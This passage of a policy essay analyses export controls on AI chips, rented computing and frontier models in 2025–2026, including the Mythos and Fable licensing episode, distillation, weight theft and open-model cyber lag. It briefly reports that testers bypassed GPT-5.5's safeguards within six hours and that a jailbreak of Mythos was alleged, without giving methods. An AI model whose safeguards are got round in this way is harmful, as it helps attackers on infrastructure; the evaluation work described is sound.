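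Mallaby went further in June 2026, arguing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* that preventing the spread of AI to criminals and terrorists matters more than keeping the lead over China. He said he would relax some chip controls in return for a joint agreement to prevent that spread. He also thinks a stronger China might make war less likely, since the United States, the only country to drop atomic bombs, did so when no other country had them. That is weak evidence, because the United States kept its monopoly for four more years and never used the bomb again.

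### What Kennan's question would pick out

Kennan asked whether a hostile power could use a region's resources to threaten North America. Most uses of frontier AI would fail this test. Market share alone would also fail it, although foreign sales pay for research and give the seller some leverage. Three groups of capabilities seem to pass, and each would need protection for a different length of time.

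1. **Attacks on essential infrastructure by people without expert skill.** Denial is worth a high cost until the operators have repaired or replaced their software. That may take months for systems that update automatically and many years for old power and water plants.
2. **Practical help in making a disease that spreads from person to person.** There is no quick repair for human biology, so the restriction would have to last until vaccines and the screening of DNA orders are much better, perhaps for decades. It is also the easiest to share with China, which has as much to fear from an epidemic as anyone.
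3. **Abilities that could overturn the military balance.** Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI that finds hidden nuclear submarines, or AI that conducts its own research fast enough to leave rivals far behind. A government would want to deny these to a rival as long as the rivalry lasts.

The case for the first group is already fairly strong. The case for the second rests more on the size of the possible harm than on evidence that current models can cause it, and the case for the third is still mostly a forecast. These groups cover much less than "frontier AI", which just means the newest systems.

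### Why the line keeps moving

A list of dangerous AI models goes out of date within months, whereas Kennan's list could last for decades because places like the Ruhr don't move. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of users, but GPT-5.5 soon completed "The Last Ones" too, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that anyone could already use GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT while Mythos was still restricted. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that open models and foreign developers would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months.

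Even if the United States keeps an eight-month lead, criminals get each dangerous ability eight months after it first appears, as long as Chinese developers publish their models. McGuire worries that better methods will eventually put such abilities into a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, and he admits he has no good answer.

Regulators would also struggle to tell which side of the line a model is on. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulated attack twice as often as the earlier version of the same name. Models also did better when testers allowed them more computing, with no sign of levelling off at the institute's limit. A model that looks safe in a test with little computing may be dangerous in the hands of someone who can afford to run it for longer.

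A developer also cannot easily sell the useful abilities and withhold the harmful ones, because repairing flaws and exploiting them both begin with finding them. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the British testers needed only six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, and it worked on every malicious cyber request they tried.

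## Chips and computing power as means of control

Dangerous abilities spread from one model to the next within months. American governments have mostly tried to control the hardware used to train and run models, because it changes more slowly. Advanced AI chips pass through several chokepoints, nearly all in the United States or friendly countries, and export licences work much better on chips than on software. The US government has had more trouble deciding whom to refuse a licence, and it has changed its policy several times since 2022.

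### Where a licence takes hold

An export licence is the US Commerce Department's permission to send a controlled item abroad. The department also claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make with American software, technology or machines. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these American inputs, so a chip made in Taiwan may need an American licence even if it never enters the United States.

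The first step is design. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and AMD, another American company, competes with it. The Commerce Department grades chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 and H200 each carry out about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Since October 2023, the United States has required a licence to export data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China.

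The second step is fabrication. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. Chinese designers would like to use TSMC too, and in late 2024 chips TSMC had made for another customer turned up inside Huawei's AI processors. A January 2025 rule requires factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless a trusted company designed it or the factory can show otherwise. The Commerce Department narrowed these exceptions in November 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers must now be based in Taiwan or one of a list of friendly countries to qualify as "authorized", which excludes Israeli companies, among others.

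TSMC in turn depends on lithography, the printing of circuits with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. The Dutch government has never licensed the export of one to China. Chinese factories can print circuits nearly as fine with older machines by printing a layer in several passes, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. The extreme ultraviolet machines are probably the strongest chokepoint of all, because whoever has them can keep making advanced chips. Similarly, a few ball-bearing grinders mattered more to CoCom than a shipload of bearings.

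An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the aims as "delaying China's development of advanced AI" and holding back the country's chip industry.

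The last step is the data centre, where an operator connects thousands of chips and supplies them with power. Until November 2026 the rules mainly covered the delivery of chips there. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older official advice that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

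### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The first broad controls came in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes the rules, says they restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. The controls required licences for the best AI chips and for American chipmaking equipment bound for advanced Chinese factories, and they barred Americans from working for those factories without permission.

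The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed down the connections and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under control. But Chinese companies had been able to buy them legally for a year, and DeepSeek later said it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s.

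The 2023 rules also covered more countries, including several in the Middle East, and the foreign offices of companies headquartered in China. A Chinese company could no longer order the chips through a foreign subsidiary, but it could apparently still rent them from someone else.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have controlled the spread of computing power throughout the world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

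- The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries, among them India, Poland and Singapore, faced a national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Vetted data-centre companies could exceed it, and small orders did not count toward it.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal.

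The framework also required a licence to export the closed weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models.

The framework was close to a perimeter defence of computing power. It would have made smuggling through a middle-tier country much harder, because a country capped at 50,000 chips could not lose many unnoticed. But it also limited purchases by friendly countries that had done nothing wrong. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and America's partners protested. In May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

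It had no replacement ready. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the next eighteen months as a gap in which data centres multiplied in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent them.

### Opening the door to the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but its total processing performance (TPP) was more than three times the 2023 threshold. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department would review such sales case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of what the company shipped to American customers or reduce the supply available to those customers, buyers had to screen their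 own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The chips therefore travelled from Taiwan to China through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff when they arrived.

Very little was known about US licences to sell AI chips to China until the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures on 19 November 2026. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) dates the approvals to between December 2025 and May 2026 and lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, account for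 31% of the approved chips.

In six months, the United States approved about seventeen times as many chips for its main rival as the Diffusion Framework would have allowed a middle-tier country under its basic cap over three years. These approvals are hard to reconcile with a policy of denial. President Trump has defended such sales by saying that the controls are for the most advanced chips, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes him calling sales of other chips "a good thing, not a bad thing".

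### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, has been in force since 19 November. It formally repeals the Diffusion Framework, including its control on model weights, and adds two main restrictions.

Chips might reach China through other countries, so exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary and the supplier reports the shipments to the bureau. Holland & Knight add that exports to the United Arab Emirates face a similar requirement, with an exception for approved buyers.

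The second covers rented computing power. An exporter needs a licence for any foreign data centre that it knows will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The operator also needs one if it starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. If the operator won't say who its customers are, the rule treats the exporter as knowing that the data centre will supply such companies above the threshold. Operators that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users.

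Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, each of these chips can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40% of that. On these assumptions, 750 chips would need almost eleven years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only about six weeks for one of 10²⁴. The threshold therefore blocks the training of very large models but not smaller ones. A Chinese company could also rent a few hundred chips at each of many separate data centres. Sites that work together count as one under the rule, so renting this way would not help much with training a single large model, but it might be enough for answering customers' requests.

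The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had lobbied for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over rented computing, and Congress has not passed it. The bureau also claims that the 2023 rule already applied where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's capacity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expects this to surprise many companies, since the 2023 text did not mention rental. A court might reject the claim, but in the meantime it could frighten some operators into dropping Chinese customers.

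Politics had a lot to do with the timing. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips to China. He returned two weeks later. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which suggests the Commerce Department was reluctant. Officials had known about rental for years, so the gap lasted because the government could not agree to close it.

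### Three ways around the controls

Licensed sales are the easiest to count, but far fewer chips have been delivered than approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that no H200 had reached a buyer by May 2026, and in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few had shipped. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped.

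China's own government was one reason for the small numbers. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. If those 600,000 chips made up all of the quarter's sales, Nvidia would have charged $4,000 for a chip that normally costs tens of thousands. Presumably, either most of them aren't included in that quarter's revenue or the 600,000 figure is too high.

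The difference between approvals and deliveries greatly affects how long training takes. By the same rough arithmetic, 10,000 H200s would take about ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, while the 150,000 approved for Tencent could do it in under three weeks.

Diversion means sending chips to China illegally, usually through a company in a third country. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, including one of its founders, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. That sum would buy about 67,000 chips in eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, a rough price for the H100 generation. The charges are unproven and the total includes other equipment, but even a fraction of it would exceed what several of China's largest internet companies had reportedly received under licence.

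The Megaspeed case is better evidence about enforcement than about quantities. On 23 November the Commerce Department put the company and six linked firms on its Entity List, so they need a licence for American exports and will probably not get one. The department had been investigating since 2024. Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and until that month a Singapore company could buy advanced chips for its own data centres without a licence. Nvidia, its main supplier, had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, seventeen months before the listing.

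These were the first additions to the list since October 2025. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the administration had held back more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. The department evidently could have enforced controls against these companies but chose not to. That may have been sensible if it secured something valuable from China in return, but it shows that enforcing controls can require a government to give up something in other negotiations.

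Better tracking of chips would help. Nvidia has software that can indicate which country a chip is working in, but the company opposes the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks. In late November Congress was considering whether to attach the bill to the annual defence act.

When Chinese companies rent chips abroad, there is no shipment into China to intercept. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after American controls on China tightened, far out of proportion to their economies. Some of those chips serve local and American customers, so import figures don't show the Chinese share. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models, suggesting that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which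 the United States has never allowed into China. Such patterns might identify the type of chip, but not whether it was smuggled into China or rented abroad.

### Whether the shortage is real

By Kahl's figures, American companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. That is a large lead, and chips are the main thing the United States has withheld. But these figures leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent from others, so Chinese companies may have been able to use considerably more than a tenth of the world's total before November 2026.

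Chinese developers and investors say the shortage hurts. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, says the November rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation together amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Zhang Yi, who runs a research firm, expects acute pressure on large-model training. Tencent's president said the rule would set back everyone in China. They had reason to speak carefully, since complaints might please Washington and annoy Beijing, and an online essay in which Chen made his case was taken down. Their testimony is therefore more believable than the usual claims of either government.

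The chip controls seem to affect the training of frontier models much more than the everyday use of AI, which is roughly what a strongpoint defence should do. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education company, says that firms building applications have barely noticed the controls, because few of them train their own models and those that do can manage with weaker chips.

Beijing's treatment of the H200, by contrast, suggests that it is not desperate for computing power, since it has left hundreds of thousands of good chips in a warehouse. It apparently prefers some shortage now, which its own companies have to endure, to continued dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

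Chinese chips are improving, partly as a result. Alibaba says it is training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips of its own design, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei's. Until recently, most Chinese companies used domestic chips only to run models and preferred Nvidia's for training, which is harder. Neither report shows that domestic chips are now as good as Nvidia's, since a developer may use them because it can't get anything else. China's factories still lack ASML's best machines and enough high-bandwidth memory.

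Zhang predicts that the move to domestic chips will become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together. American controls have given Chinese companies a reason to switch, as CoCom's restrictions did for European buyers. But in 2015, seven years before the controls, China adopted ambitious targets for making its own chips, and it would have pursued them without the controls. The controls also slow the domestic industry by denying it equipment it needs. Their overall effect on the industry's speed can't be measured directly, because no one can observe how it would have developed if China could still buy freely.

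Nvidia has said that China used to account for a fifth to a quarter of its data-centre sales. A rough estimate is that if Chinese companies had kept buying a fifth of the world's AI chips, they would now own about twice as much computing power as Kahl's figures show. The difference may be larger, because Chinese demand has grown enormously, or smaller, because of rented computing power and smuggled chips.

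The controls have cost the United States little so far. Buyers elsewhere have wanted more advanced chips than TSMC could make, so Nvidia could usually sell the chips barred from China to other customers. Without this shortage, the January 2026 condition about American supply would have been pointless. If the shortage ends, each refusal will cost Nvidia a sale, and the policy will become more expensive for the United States.

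### How long denial lasts

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with less computing. Suppose that today a certain dangerous ability takes a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and that export controls hold some group to 10²⁴. The group needs a hundredfold gain in efficiency. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it has to wait

t = log(100) / log(g) years

The same formula shows what a smaller restriction achieves. A control that halves an actor's computing power delays it by log(2) / log(g) years.

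| Gain in efficiency per year | Wait for a hundredfold gain | Delay from halving an actor's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8 months |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5 months |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 3 months |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2 months |

If controls have roughly halved Chinese companies' computing power, the last column suggests that they have delayed Chinese developers by between two and eight months. This crude estimate treats computing power as the only thing holding them back. A control that left them with a tenth of the computing power they would otherwise have had would delay them by half the wait in the middle column, or between about seven months and two years.

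Published estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60, mainly because researchers measure different things. The low estimates tend to come from tests of how well a model predicts text, which mostly reflect improvements in the first and longest stage of training. The high estimates tend to come from scores on mathematics, science or programming questions. Those scores also benefit from better data and from later training aimed at such questions, and some developers may tune small models to do well on the tests without making them much more capable in general.

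The rate of progress also depends on whether we measure the leading developer or its followers. The first developer to reach an ability has to discover how, while a follower can read about the methods and train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. A distilled model can look more efficient than it is because the calculation leaves out the computing used to train the model it learned from. For containment, the follower's rate is usually the one that matters, so the higher estimates may be more accurate where distillation is easy. However, some improvements pay off only in very large training runs, and a group limited to 10²⁴ operations would miss them. Few companies now disclose how much computing they use, so researchers often have to estimate that too.

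If the leading developers quadruple the computing in their largest runs every year, those runs will grow from 10²⁶ to about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in the 2.6 years that the second row allows. The group with 10²⁴ will by then have matched today's frontier, but its disadvantage in computing power will have grown from a hundredfold to about 3,500-fold. This could satisfy a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but a hospital or power company that today's frontier model could break into would still have to repair its systems within those 2.6 years.

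## Controlling access to the models themselves

Chip controls slow the training of future models but do much less to contain a model that already exists. Its abilities can spread in five ways: customers use it over the internet, competitors train their own models on its answers, thieves copy its weights, its developer publishes the weights, or another company independently develops an equally capable model. Of these routes, governments have the most power over customers' access through the internet, and the United States used that power in June 2026.

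### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5 itself only to approved institutions. The Miami Herald cites a person close to the company who said that government officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release beforehand.

Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Under American export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither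 a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so late that evening it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 to go to named organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he gave no details. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude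 Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Fable 5 returned abroad on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

### What alarmed the government

According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. That risk already existed on 9 June, so it does not explain why he acted on 12 June.

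Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, collects conflicting accounts of the trigger. Another company had reported a "jailbreak" of Mythos, a way around its safeguards, which alarmed officials. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said other models on the market would do the same things. A security researcher who had seen the work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. According to a single source, a China-linked group had also gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, but Anthropic said officials had never raised this.

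The accounts imply different policies. Hoefer distinguishes controls on new abilities from controls on any sensitive ability, even one that other models already have. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the order denied an adversary very little. The government could reply that it cannot wait for proof, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread.

Hoefer expects officials to drift toward the broader kind of control because it is easier to administer. It requires them to test only one model, whereas judging what is new requires up-to-date knowledge of every comparable model in the world. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models before release, could attempt that judgment. But when Lutnick wrote his letter, the government had no published standard linking test results to restrictions.

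### Whether answering a question is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, without publishing a rule or inviting comments first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

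The letter relied on two provisions, and neither fits well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, while the order covered nearly everyone in the world. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The department had apparently never used that power before.

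The harder problem is whether access to a model counts as an "export". Under the rules, a company makes a "deemed export" if it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, but a Fable customer sees neither the source code nor the weights. In 2016 the department wrote that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it had already classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

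The government's best argument rests on distillation. If a competitor can copy the model from enough of its answers, then selling answers amounts to releasing the model slowly. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Companies sell programs as object code, the form a machine runs, and a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison seems right as a reading of the rules, but it does not show that distillation is harmless, and Congress could change the rules.

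A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, but the order's withdrawal a week later may have left the court little to decide. The government's power to issue such an order again is therefore uncertain, as is its power over rented computing. Congress has not clearly granted either. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

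### A precise switch and a blunt category

A company that hosts its own model can cut off a single account, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the attackers in Mexico. The June order was blunt because it restricted access by nationality, which an email address and a credit card do not reveal. An order against named customers, or against one use of the models, would probably have left most of the world with access. With a few months' notice, Anthropic could also have checked passports, though it would have lost some customers and users would have lost some privacy.

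The order also affected the American side. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, so the order locked out a smaller share. But if it had lasted, some engineers would have had good reason to take jobs elsewhere, which could have sped up the spread of the skills needed to build these models.

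Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the order helped rivals. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as free of borders. They say the timing was no coincidence. But such a model can't be trained overnight, so the order can have affected only the release date and the advertising.

On the other hand, Anthropic tightened Fable's safeguards, and for 18 days nobody could exploit whatever weakness the other company had found. If the weakness was serious, that was a gain. The government might have achieved it with less harm, since an executive order of 2 June had already provided for a voluntary review of new models' cyber abilities before release. Officials had apparently tested Fable 5 in any case and allowed its release.

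### Learning from the answers

Cutting off access to a model does not take back the answers it has already given, and other developers can train their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders cannot check its count. OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek the same month. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share information with American companies.

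Distillation is hard to stop because few of the accounts involved would look odd alone. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A provider therefore has to find the pattern across accounts. It can close the accounts it finds and share what it learns with other providers. It can also reveal less about how the model reached its answers, but that makes the product less useful to honest customers.

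They also suggest a limit to what distillation can do. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the collection would total 16 billion. Developers train large models on more than ten trillion, so these answers would add at most about 0.2%, and a copier would still have to pay for the first and longest stage of training. Worked answers are far more useful in the later stages, when developers teach a model to solve problems and use tools, and a few billion tokens may make a large difference there.

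Distilled abilities may also be uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why a strong Chinese model did badly at writing attacks on software. One possible reason is that American models refuse many such requests, so someone copying them collects few examples to learn from. If so, a safeguard against misuse also partly protects against copying, and a jailbreak weakens both protections. This is a hypothesis, and a shortage of computing power or a decision to train on other things could also explain the result.

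### Theft and rediscovery

A thief who takes the weights also gets abilities that the developer never offered to the public. Developers can restrict which employees have access to the weights, keep the weights on a few closely watched machines and limit how much data leaves the building. Limiting outgoing data helps because the files are large. Kimi K3, the model in The Decoder's report, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which would take about six hours to send at a billion bits a second and more than eight months at a million. But the same file fits on a pocket-sized disk, so developers who limit network traffic must still trust the people with access to the weights.

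In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five levels of security for model weights. The highest would protect against the most capable states even when they made theft a priority. They thought that reaching it would take years and help from governments. A developer releasing a new model every few months is unlikely to wait that long. A careful thief would also keep the theft secret, so a government might go on believing in a lead that had already disappeared.

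American law now does little specifically to stop the export of model weights, because the November 2026 chip rule formally repealed the Diffusion Framework's licence requirement. That requirement would have restricted the countries where a company could store its weights, though it would not have stopped a spy from stealing them.

A competitor may be able to match a model without stealing or copying it. By late July 2026, about three months after Mythos Preview first completed the British institute's simulated network attack, four publicly released closed models had also completed it. Some of their developers probably learned from published research or from engineers who changed jobs, and knowing that something is possible also helps. Controls on a finished model do not prevent any of this. Only limits on computing power slow it down, and the leading American companies have more of that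 than their Chinese rivals.

### How far behind the open models are

Publication is the only one of the five routes that a developer both chooses and cannot reverse. After publishing a model, the developer can no longer monitor its users, ban them or repair a safeguard that fails. A government can still hope for a delay before open models gain each dangerous ability.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. The conversion into months is rough, because each score has a margin of error of several points and the same 8 points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 from its GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months later. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed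 five months earlier.

*How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. A measured gap of four months would then really be nearly eight. One likely reason is that developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

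For containment, open models' lag in dangerous abilities matters more than their general lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts their lag in cyber abilities at 4 to 7 months. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert level. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Most of the open models the institute tested in 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap appeared to be closing.

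The open models were also cheaper. A long attack run cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. The institute warns that its range does not show how soon open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Kimi K3 was an early test of that. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights afterwards. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before then, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results. One test used 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measured how far a model could get toward a working attack. The other used the 32-step simulated corporate network.

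| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was far behind on the most dangerous step, taking control of the program. That lag can't be measured in months, because no open model had completed the step in this test. On the network, Kimi K3 averaged about as many steps as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February, so its lag there was a little over five months. One complete attack in ten attempts is a low success rate, but an attacker with a cheap model can try again.

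UK AISI and CAISI call the comparison preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based on the browser test alone. The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their maximum ability, so the public versions would have helped an attacker less. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

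The gap has not closed since then. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the model 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on an index of cyber ability.

| What the tests measured | Source and date | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short cyber tasks | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
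| Long simulated attacks | AISI, July 2026 | Nearly 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Understanding furniture assembly from photographs | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber ability, combined index | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so the October number does not prove that the lag has grown since July. In each test, the lag was a matter of months.

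### Beijing's draft limits

Nearly all the leading open-weight models come from China, so the lag depends heavily on what the Chinese government allows. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed to add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the terms. A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three tests:

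- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

The draft bans the export of some tools for writing malicious code and requires a licence for advanced tools that find software flaws. Selling hosted access from China would not need a licence, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad would. The commerce ministry cited the risk that non-state groups would attack infrastructure and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

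ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) checked which models the thresholds would catch. No Chinese model had come near 10²⁶ operations. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, which is some evidence that the chip controls are having an effect. Only four models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion weights, and a developer could deliberately stay just under that number. The top-ten test could catch almost any good model, because the draft does not specify whose ranking counts.

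It is unclear whether the draft would restrict open release. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for open-source technology. A company might therefore need a licence to publish its weights, but not to export them once they are public. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Since October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which gives Beijing a record of who is sending what abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the main rules as a proposal on 3 December. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it could stop the outflow but has not decided to do so.

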